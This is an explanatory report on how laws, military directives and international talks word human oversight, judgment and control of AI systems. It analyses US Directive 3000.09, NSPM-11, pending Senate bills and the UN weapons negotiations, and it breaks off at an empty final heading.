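# How AI policy documents word human oversight, review and control, and what the wording commits anyone to

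## What do "oversight", "review", "judgment" and "control" mean, and how can wording weaken them?

Human oversight is the general term for people watching an AI system and, under some arrangements, being able to act on what they see. Laws, military directives, government strategies and company policies nearly all promise it in some form, but they variously call it oversight, control, judgment, review, intervention or involvement. These words differ in meaning, and the differences determine what a person affected by the system can count on. A hospital that promises to "monitor" its software keeps the promise if a nurse sits in front of a screen, even if the nurse can't change anything on it.

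Monitoring means observing a system's operation or outputs, without any stated power to change them. Human review means that a person examines one particular output or decision, before or after it takes effect. Human judgment means that a person assesses whether an action is right or lawful, and a military commander may do this long before a weapon reaches its target. Meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, stands for the demand that people keep real and informed control over the use of force. Intervention capacity is the authority, technical means, information and time a person needs to change, refuse or stop what a system does. A document can use any of the other terms without providing this capacity.

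### Watching a system and being able to change it

The confusion between these terms predates AI. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes research on company boards in which some writers treat control, monitoring and oversight as synonyms. The paper takes a definition of control from this research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight means watching over what others do without doing it oneself. The paper classes AI safeguards as control if they operate before or during a system's use and aim to prevent failures. It classes them as oversight if they operate afterwards, or belong to management or policy, and aim to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. The two are linked, because an alarm that alerts an engineer to odd behaviour can help prevent a failure only if the engineer also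 has a control to use.

Other definitions of oversight include the power to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when the risks call for it. In its hospital example, software marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient, a safety officer watches for a slow decline in accuracy across many patients, and the clinical lead can suspend the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also defines oversight as including the ability to intervene if necessary.

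So an official who can only read weekly reports on a system and write memos about them exercises oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but probably not in the EDPS's. A reader who finds only the phrase "human oversight" in a policy cannot tell which sense the drafters meant, and replacing it with "control" would not make the policy clearer. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector is part of the system's control if managers treat the line and the inspector as one system, but oversees the machine from outside if they treat them as two. Because the inspector can reject a faulty product in both cases, a document needs to state that power.

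### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the policy debate relies on the metaphor of a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe early diagrams of remotely operated machines, which show a literal loop: sensor readings travel to a person, and the person's instructions travel back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" just means passing on information, normally without expecting them to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" blurs these two meanings and so reassures people without telling them what the human does. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing.

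A training card for project teams at the UK Ministry of Defence, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, sets out the common usage of three terms. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's input at every stage. With a human on the loop, the system runs while a person monitors it and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it runs without any real-time human involvement. The card warns that these terms are ambiguous until somebody specifies the loop. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then turns on its own radar, finds the target and calculates the intercept. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the launch, but nobody is if it covers only the guidance.

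*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture with a causal test, which is whether the process would produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop. Their role is "constitutive", and they act as a gate. If the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them, the person is on the loop. That role is "corrective", and the person acts as a switch. An influential scale of automation from 2000 places a computer that acts if the human approves one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux point out that the human's role changes in kind between those two steps, because only the second computer acts if the human does nothing. By the same reasoning, a mandatory signature puts the signatory in the loop, even if signing has become routine.

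Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of supervision by people on the loop, according to when they act. A synchronous supervisor can intervene before a given output takes effect. An asynchronous supervisor reads logs or audits afterward and changes the system's future behavior. An anticipatory supervisor sets limits on the system in advance and revises them after seeing how it behaves within them. If a hospital holds a day's results until someone has checked the batch, the check is synchronous despite the delay, because it can stop an error from reaching a patient. The other two modes can't protect that patient from that error.

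A person is out of the loop for a decision when they don't have to approve it and can't override it. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver's role depends on the decision. A driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes. The same driver is on the loop for the route if the car selects it and the driver can override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has anticipatory influence. The taxonomy doesn't remove the ambiguity in the missile example, but a drafter who uses it has to say which decision the human can affect.

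Effective oversight requires the right position in the process, but that position is not enough. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "overseer" for a person on the loop who is prepared for the role, can monitor consciously, and can intervene to reduce risk substantially. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which prior approval also counts as oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise gives reason for caution about approval, describing approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, which turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Supervision from on the loop is also weak in one respect, because it depends on vigilance that people find hard to sustain.

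### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions a person would need to meet to do that.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A "mere observer" fails this condition, as does someone whose stop button doesn't work. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A person working beside a factory robot may need to halt it at once, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may need only to disregard a ranking and report the fault. In an example from the EDPS, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

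Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through. A person cannot do this when exhausted, or when the work is so dull that any normal person's attention would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set volume targets. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, although the fault lay mostly in the managers' intentions.

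Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, an organisation that gives its reviewer too little information or power also loses much of its justification for blaming the reviewer when something goes wrong. Time affects several of the conditions. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override available for only a split second gives the reviewer little power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and acknowledge that they leave open how much power and knowledge is "sufficient", so the conditions are more useful for identifying what an arrangement lacks than for certifying that it works.

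### Five questions for any clause

The taxonomy and the four conditions describe people at work. A policy document is only text, but a reader can check whether the text secures what those people would need:

1. Who has the task, by name or by role?
2. What may that person do: watch, comment, change an output, stop the system?
3. When may they do it: before an output takes effect, while the system runs, or afterwards?
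4. What information and how much time do they have?
5. Does the duty bind, and whom does it bind?

Oversight needs to be explicitly assigned, and even then it can go wrong. Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), on AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, argues that a person in the loop provides no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change.

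No question covers fitting intentions, because no clause can make a reviewer care. But a clause can remove reasons not to care. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority that lets operators halt an entire system without risk of reprisal. Conversely, the question of whether the duty is binding matches none of the four conditions. A hospital may give its nurses all the power and time they need, but it can take both away next month if nothing obliges it to continue.

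### How wording weakens a duty

The simplest way to weaken a duty is to change the verb. In technical standards, "shall" marks a binding requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015). "Shall" also means "must" in EU legislation. But conventions differ between institutions, so changing the verb doesn't always change the duty. Under a Pentagon drafting notice, DoD's *General changes to all standards*, writers use "must" and "will" instead of "shall" for required action. A change from "shall" to "will" between two versions of a US military directive is therefore a change of house style.

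A drafter can also keep the strong verb but apply it to the system's design instead of its use. "The system shall be designed to allow human intervention" is binding, but the manufacturer can satisfy it in full before anyone uses the system. The duty is useful because people cannot intervene without a means of doing so, but it does not require anyone to be available to intervene once the system is running.

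Qualifiers such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "where feasible" can also weaken a commitment. The EU's AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" in the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues read this to mean that not every measure needs full implementation in every system, which gives flexibility but creates legal uncertainty. Some flexibility is hard to avoid, and their own definition relies on the word "sufficient". Qualifiers cause trouble in practice because the organisation under the duty is usually the first to decide what they mean.

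The Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025) warns against the passive voice, noting that a passive sentence "frequently omits the doer of the action". One of its examples is a rule that a copy of a board's minutes "must be forwarded to the members". The corrected version says that the Chair must forward it. "Outputs must be reviewed" has the same gap. The requirement is binding, but no particular person breaks it if the outputs go unreviewed.

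Lists can have the same effect when they open with "can include". The sentence "Oversight measures can include a stop button" is true even of a system without one. Readers can easily mistake this kind of detail for a commitment. The EDPS's checklist is unusually exact about powers and time, with items for a written statement that operators may override the system, a maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks during oversight. But the EDPS presents these as features that oversight "could have", in a tool meant for self-assessment and not for formal compliance.

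### One clause in five strengths

Suppose that a hospital uses a tool to sort incoming cases by urgency. The tool handles 600 cases in an eight-hour shift, and one nurse reviews its work. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, which leaves 48 seconds a case, or 45 if the nurse takes a half-hour break. The hospital's policy could word the nurse's role in any of these ways:

| Wording | Who | What and when | Information and time | Does it bind the hospital? |
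|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The duty nurse must read each patient's record and approve or correct the tool's category before it takes effect." | Duty nurse | Approve or correct every case, beforehand | The record; no minimum time | Yes |
| "The duty nurse must monitor the tool's categories throughout the shift and correct any errors." | Duty nurse | Correct any case, while the tool runs | Not stated | Yes |
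| "The tool must be designed to allow staff to override its categories." | "Staff" | Override, at no stated time | Not stated | Only in its choice of tool |
| "The hospital should arrange human review where feasible. Measures can include checks on a sample of past cases." | Nobody | Examine some cases, perhaps afterwards | Not stated | No |
| "Appropriate human oversight is ensured." | Nobody | Not stated | Not stated | To something, but the text does not settle what |

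Under prior approval, the hospital may not act on any category that the nurse has not approved. If a proper look at a record takes three minutes, which is probably a low estimate, one nurse can review 160 cases in a shift. The hospital must then put four nurses on the shift or leave 440 patients waiting. To appear to comply, one nurse could instead click through all 600 cases, and an auditor would struggle to prove from the log that the nurse had not read the records. A workload limit like the one in the EDPS's checklist would close that gap. If the policy added "and no nurse may review more than 160 cases in a shift", the hospital would have to hire enough nurses to review every case.

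The monitoring clause requires the hospital to keep a nurse on duty with a working means of correction, but the tool's categories take effect by default and the nurse need not open every case. This could be safer. A nurse who concentrates on the 60 cases where the tool is least certain has eight minutes for each, and Baum and Laux argue that such supervision, done well, can protect people better than perfunctory approval. However, the other 540 cases go through unexamined, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own competence. Experiments can test whether reviewers catch the errors in the cases they do examine.

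For the same reason, ranking clauses by strictness can mislead. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses a five-step scale that runs from no requirement for human oversight, through oversight that is "encouraged but not mandated", to a human in the loop for all critical decisions. If triage counts as critical, the prior-approval wording belongs on the top step, even when each case gets only 48 seconds. The framework grades override and shutdown mechanisms separately, which helps because a person can be responsible for approving decisions without having any power to stop the tool.

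The design clause only requires the hospital to buy a tool with an override function. The hospital therefore still complies on a night when no nurse is on duty to use it.

The clause that uses "should" is a recommendation, so the hospital is free to do nothing. If it does choose to check past cases, it might check one in ten, the example rate in the EDPS's checklist. That would be 60 cases a shift, checked after the tool's categories had already set the order in which patients saw a doctor. The checks may lead the hospital to correct the tool, which would help later patients.

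"Appropriate human oversight is ensured" leaves out who oversees, what they do and when, and "appropriate" sets no definite standard. The hospital could meet it by having four nurses approve every case or, by its own interpretation, by having a manager look at a quarterly chart of waiting times. A court or regulator might require more, if anyone has standing to raise the question there.

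## How do military directives word the human role in the use of force?

The US military's policy on weapons that choose their own targets also depends on the word "appropriate". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that the design of such weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2017 revision only updated titles and references. The directive's replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the quoted words.

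The directive is an internal order that binds the department's offices, services and commands, but not the CIA, which has also used armed drones. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

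### A duty to design for judgment

The central sentence of the Pentagon's 2012 directive was that weapons "shall be designed to allow" human judgment. The 2023 version changed "shall" to "will". At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official confirmed to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, that the change only reflects house style.

The phrase "designed to allow" matters more. It describes how the weapon is built, just as the hospital clause describes a tool with an override function. A second provision, on use, requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. It does not require them to make a judgment at any particular moment.

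The 2012 sentence also left out who must do the designing. In 2023 the Department of Defense gave that task to the secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies.

Neither version defines "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. The article adds that the standard does not require operators to be in constant control. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must verify before development starts that the design allows for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Because planning comes before launch, this wording suggests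 that a commander's decision to send a weapon into an area can count as exercising judgment.

The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars by itself. Suppose a commander launches a weapon of this kind against any radar of a certain type within a 20-kilometre square over the next two hours. The commander has judged that the radars there are military and that few civilians live nearby. The weapon then picks a radar, and nobody approves the strike. If a crew parks a mobile radar beside a school after the launch, the central sentence does not require that anyone be able to call the weapon off.

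Other clauses come closer to requiring that people be able to intervene. Both versions require an interface with clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". The 2023 version also includes the department's 2020 AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show "unintended behavior". That principle would not cover a weapon that attacks the type of radar it was built to attack, because the weapon is behaving as intended. A procedure for switching a weapon off helps only while the operator has a working link to it and time to act.

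The directive's clearest statement of a power to intervene is its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be of this type, but those that are can sometimes skip a layer of review.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

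The department removed the word "human" from several definitions in 2023. "Human operator" became "operator", and "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised". The meaning did not change, because both versions define an operator as a person. A Pentagon official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, called the whole update "a clarification, not a major change". That is mostly right, though some of the smaller edits change a duty.

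| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person using the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person | None |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| A weapon that cannot keep to those limits | Must stop, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Must stop, or "obtain" operator input before continuing | Slightly tighter |
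| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a type of target does not count | Tighter |
| Loss of communications | A design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No such rule | Looser, in part |
| "Unintended engagement" | Force resulting in damage to unintended persons or objects | Force against unintended persons or objects | Disputed |

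The limits on time and area contain no numbers. They depend on what the commander and operator intended, so a commander who intends a long mission over a wide area has set a loose limit. Human Rights Watch still counts the addition of area as an improvement. The area limit also gives reviewers something to test, since a weapon that leaves the intended area has failed regardless of what it hits.

Human Rights Watch objects that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure". The newer phrase is arguably more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. But somebody now has to decide how much confidence is enough, and the directive sets no threshold.

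The new definition of a specific target group sets how much of the target selection a person must do for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as such a group but a particular model of tank does not, so the radar hunter above counts as autonomous. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the original human selection still covers those tanks, or whether the drones may now hunt them one by one.

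The Department of Defense's 2012 directive said that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its communications link, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. Some of its effect survives, because a weapon built to pick new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and so does not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. But the directive no longer includes an explicit instruction to designers about how the weapon must fail. Jamming is common enough for this to matter. In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian airfields with drones that could carry on to their targets after losing the pilot's signal.

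Human Rights Watch reads the new definition of "unintended engagement" as leaving out unintended harm from attacks on intended targets, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. The Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the term. Both versions also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which weakens the objection.

### Which weapons escape senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon allows for appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people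 and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it.

Under the 2023 version, four groups of weapons do not need this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that engage only equipment in order to defend deployed drones and other remotely piloted or autonomous craft.
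4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

In 2012 there were three groups. The exemption for defensive weapons covered only the defence of bases and craft with people in them, and it did not cover weapons that select humans as targets. The third group in the current list is new, and the second now also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. The older exemption had an obvious reason, since people were under attack and there might be no time to ask permission, but the new one can apply when only machines are at risk.

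The second and third exemptions require operator supervision, so here the directive does treat the power to intervene as a safeguard. But the second exemption is for attacks that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for an operator to approve each shot. The operator may have only seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. The department sets no minimum time and relies on the phrase "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The second exemption therefore lets a weapon skip senior review because an operator can stop it, in the very conditions where stopping it would be hardest.

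The 2023 version is stricter in another respect, because it requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Human Rights Watch accepts that the revised rules could answer an old criticism that early armed drones escaped proper scrutiny because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. Its larger complaint is that the directive prohibits nothing outright. A weapon that selects people as targets remains permissible if the three officials approve it, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

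People outside the Pentagon don't know how strictly the officials read "appropriate". Human Rights Watch quotes a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

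### Why the Pentagon prefers "judgment" to "control"

The 2023 text omits the 2012 text's several references to "loss of control" of a weapon. The official at the January 2023 briefing told Human Rights Watch and others that the department had removed the word "control" "for technical accuracy". The official said that people had kept asking what the word meant and how it differed from "judgment", and that it was "cleaner" to concentrate on judgment. By then, the United States had repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks.

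This explains little, because "judgment" is no better defined than "control". Human Rights Watch complains that it is unclear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The three officials decide for the weapons they review, which partly answers the second point, but they have published no criteria.

The department also kept the word "control" in some places. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained over the decision to select" its targets. Most of the deleted phrases concerned a different danger, an enemy taking over the weapon, which the new text still covers as interference by "unauthorized parties", so the edit itself changed little.

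The disagreement over whether the standard should be "judgment" or "control" is more serious. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A commander who judges an attack lawful and launches a weapon, but cannot stop it if the facts change, meets a requirement for judgment but probably not one for control.

A better argument for the department's choice than the one its official gave is that a strict requirement of control until impact would rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Nobody steers an AMRAAM missile after it switches on its own radar, for example, yet few people think that a pilot who fires one has given up responsibility for the shot. But the word "judgment" does not distinguish a missile that flies for a minute from a drone that searches for a day. That distinction has to come from the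 limits on time and area, which depend on the commander's intentions.

### "Always in the loop"

Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says Pelini was "simply wrong".

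A department official repeated the claim in June 2026, telling NOTUS that established policy included "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official attributed this to the directive, claiming it maintained that operators of autonomous systems had "always been in the loop".

Neither version contains the phrase "in the loop". Both define a class of weapons that engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and both set out how senior officials can approve them. The approval procedure implies that neither version requires a person to consent to each strike.

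The statement might still describe practice accurately. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no reports that US forces had deployed an offensive weapon in fully autonomous mode, though the department had not directly denied it. Some weapons that could act alone are used under tighter rules. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

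The statement could also be true if "the loop" includes switching the weapon on, but then the commander who launched the radar hunter is in the loop for a strike that nobody approved. Either way, the reassurance depends on how the military currently chooses to use its weapons. A commander would need senior approval to use such a drone offensively in an autonomous mode, but the department would not need to change its policy.

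### The order to rewrite the directive

White House policy takes precedence over the Pentagon's. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security, with a framework that forbade, among other uses of AI, removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a much firmer commitment than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it covered only nuclear weapons.

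President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, so the earlier public promise to keep people in nuclear decisions has gone. The omission does not show that anyone has permission to take people out of those decisions, because NSPM-11 orders a classified annex and other nuclear policies may contain the same rule.

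NSPM-11 uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a passage accusing competitors of using military AI with little regard for it, and never uses "human judgment". The memorandum instead requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties.

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor how a system runs and what results from it, and to "take corrective action". This is better than a promise of oversight alone because it adds a power to act. It would even cover the radar beside the school, if someone could correct the weapon's course in time. But the definition ends with "as needed", and it does not specify who must have this ability or by when they must be able to use it. The duty also applies to how the technology is designed, and an agency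 could meet it with a correction made after the event.

NSPM-11 also ordered the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The stated purpose is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the new version curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment, and requested answers by 26 June (Gallego 2026). Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, told NOTUS that possible changes were less of a worry because the military would want weapons it could rely on.

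Searches in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found neither an updated text nor any report that the department had issued one. The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to pursue the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new four-star command for drones and other unmanned systems that would begin operating by October 2027, but it does not mention a new directive. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, and the contents of any update are unknown.

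### The Senate's attempt to write it into law

A directive lasts only as long as the department chooses to keep it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the central phrase into statute (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording requires people to exercise judgment, which goes further than requiring a design that allows for it.

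The bill adds a second standard, that weapons must be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), uses the same phrase. Responsibility alone would be a poor substitute for control, because the law can hold a commander responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop.

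The committee therefore listed what a weapon must provide, which the Pentagon had avoided doing. The weapon must allow human operators to supervise it and include methods for intervention or termination, with fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. It must also give the people in charge adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected its targets. These requirements come close to intervention capacity because they cover authority, technical means and information, but like the directive, they do not cover the time needed to intervene.

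According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), a bill would essentially ban the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS observed that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. A lawyer for the department could argue that a commander incorporates judgment by planning the mission well. The bill is stricter on nuclear weapons, where it would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to initiate a launch or detonation.

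The committee still supports autonomous weapons. It urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its text largely follows a bill that Coons and Reed (2026) had introduced two days earlier with the aim of "maximizing autonomy". The House committee's version mainly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion. In the summer of 2026, Liang judged that it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

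A separate bipartisan bill sounds stricter but could turn out weaker. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", the department could choose the least demanding of the three, and a person watching a screen might be enough. The bill's other main rule is more exact. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, except in missile defence.

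### British policy and the Political Declaration

Britain combines "control" with looser wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British defence ministry's position as "meaningful human control" achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners want the first phrase, which Washington resists. The second explains how Britain intends to achieve that control, and makes the commitment much weaker. "Involvement" is the broadest word in this debate, since it covers anyone who plans a mission or switches on a weapon. "Context-appropriate" leaves the amount of involvement open, as "appropriate levels" does in the American text.

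The ministry's more recent rulebook on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", nearly the same wording as one of the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. All of these formulas let the armed forces decide what is appropriate.

The United States has also tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that it launched in February 2023 and that dozens of states have since endorsed. The first version called on states to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The November 2023 version omits that sentence, so endorsing the later text does not commit a state to keeping people in control of nuclear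 decisions.

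## How did UN talks move from "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"?

The talks that could replace voluntary promises with a binding rule take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block proposed wording. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts, made up largely of diplomats and military lawyers, has met to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems. Campaigners began by calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013, but the text the group adopted in September 2026 calls for "control and human judgment".

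### How "meaningful" dropped out

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over each attack, which is stricter than requiring control over the decision to buy or deploy a weapon. Without the word "meaningful", a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target, could count as being in control.

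In 2019, the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles without adopting the phrase "meaningful human control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online guide to the talks, reprints some of them. The principles keep people responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. But they describe what people do as "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Testing targeting software in a laboratory is one such interaction, so the term guarantees little about the role of the officer who launches the weapon.

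The group's 2023 report was more practical. According to Digital Watch's summary, it said states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators adequately. A commander can set such limits before launch, and they still work if nobody can contact the weapon afterwards. Later drafts based much of their account of human control on these limits.

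### The rolling text

The parties then gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed governments that oppose a treaty to help draft what might become one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered the proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions.

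The December draft also listed measures through which states "should" provide this judgment and control:

- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
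- Prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make it possible to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" build in a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Only the deactivation measure deals directly with stopping a weapon that is already running, and the wording "and/or" lets states avoid even that. A state could fit a timer that disables the weapon after two hours and leave the commander no way to stop it sooner. The limit on engagements might protect people better. If the weapon in the earlier example, which hunts radars across a 20-kilometre square, may strike only once before it needs new authority, the commander has to look at the situation again before a second strike.

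*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes a clear distinction Pakistan had drawn between human judgment and human control in September 2025. In Pakistan's account, human judgment covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the ability to carry out those judgments, including the authority to start an attack and the ability to halt or redirect one in progress. Control therefore includes much of what might be called the capacity to intervene, while judgment includes none of it.

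### One paragraph in several versions

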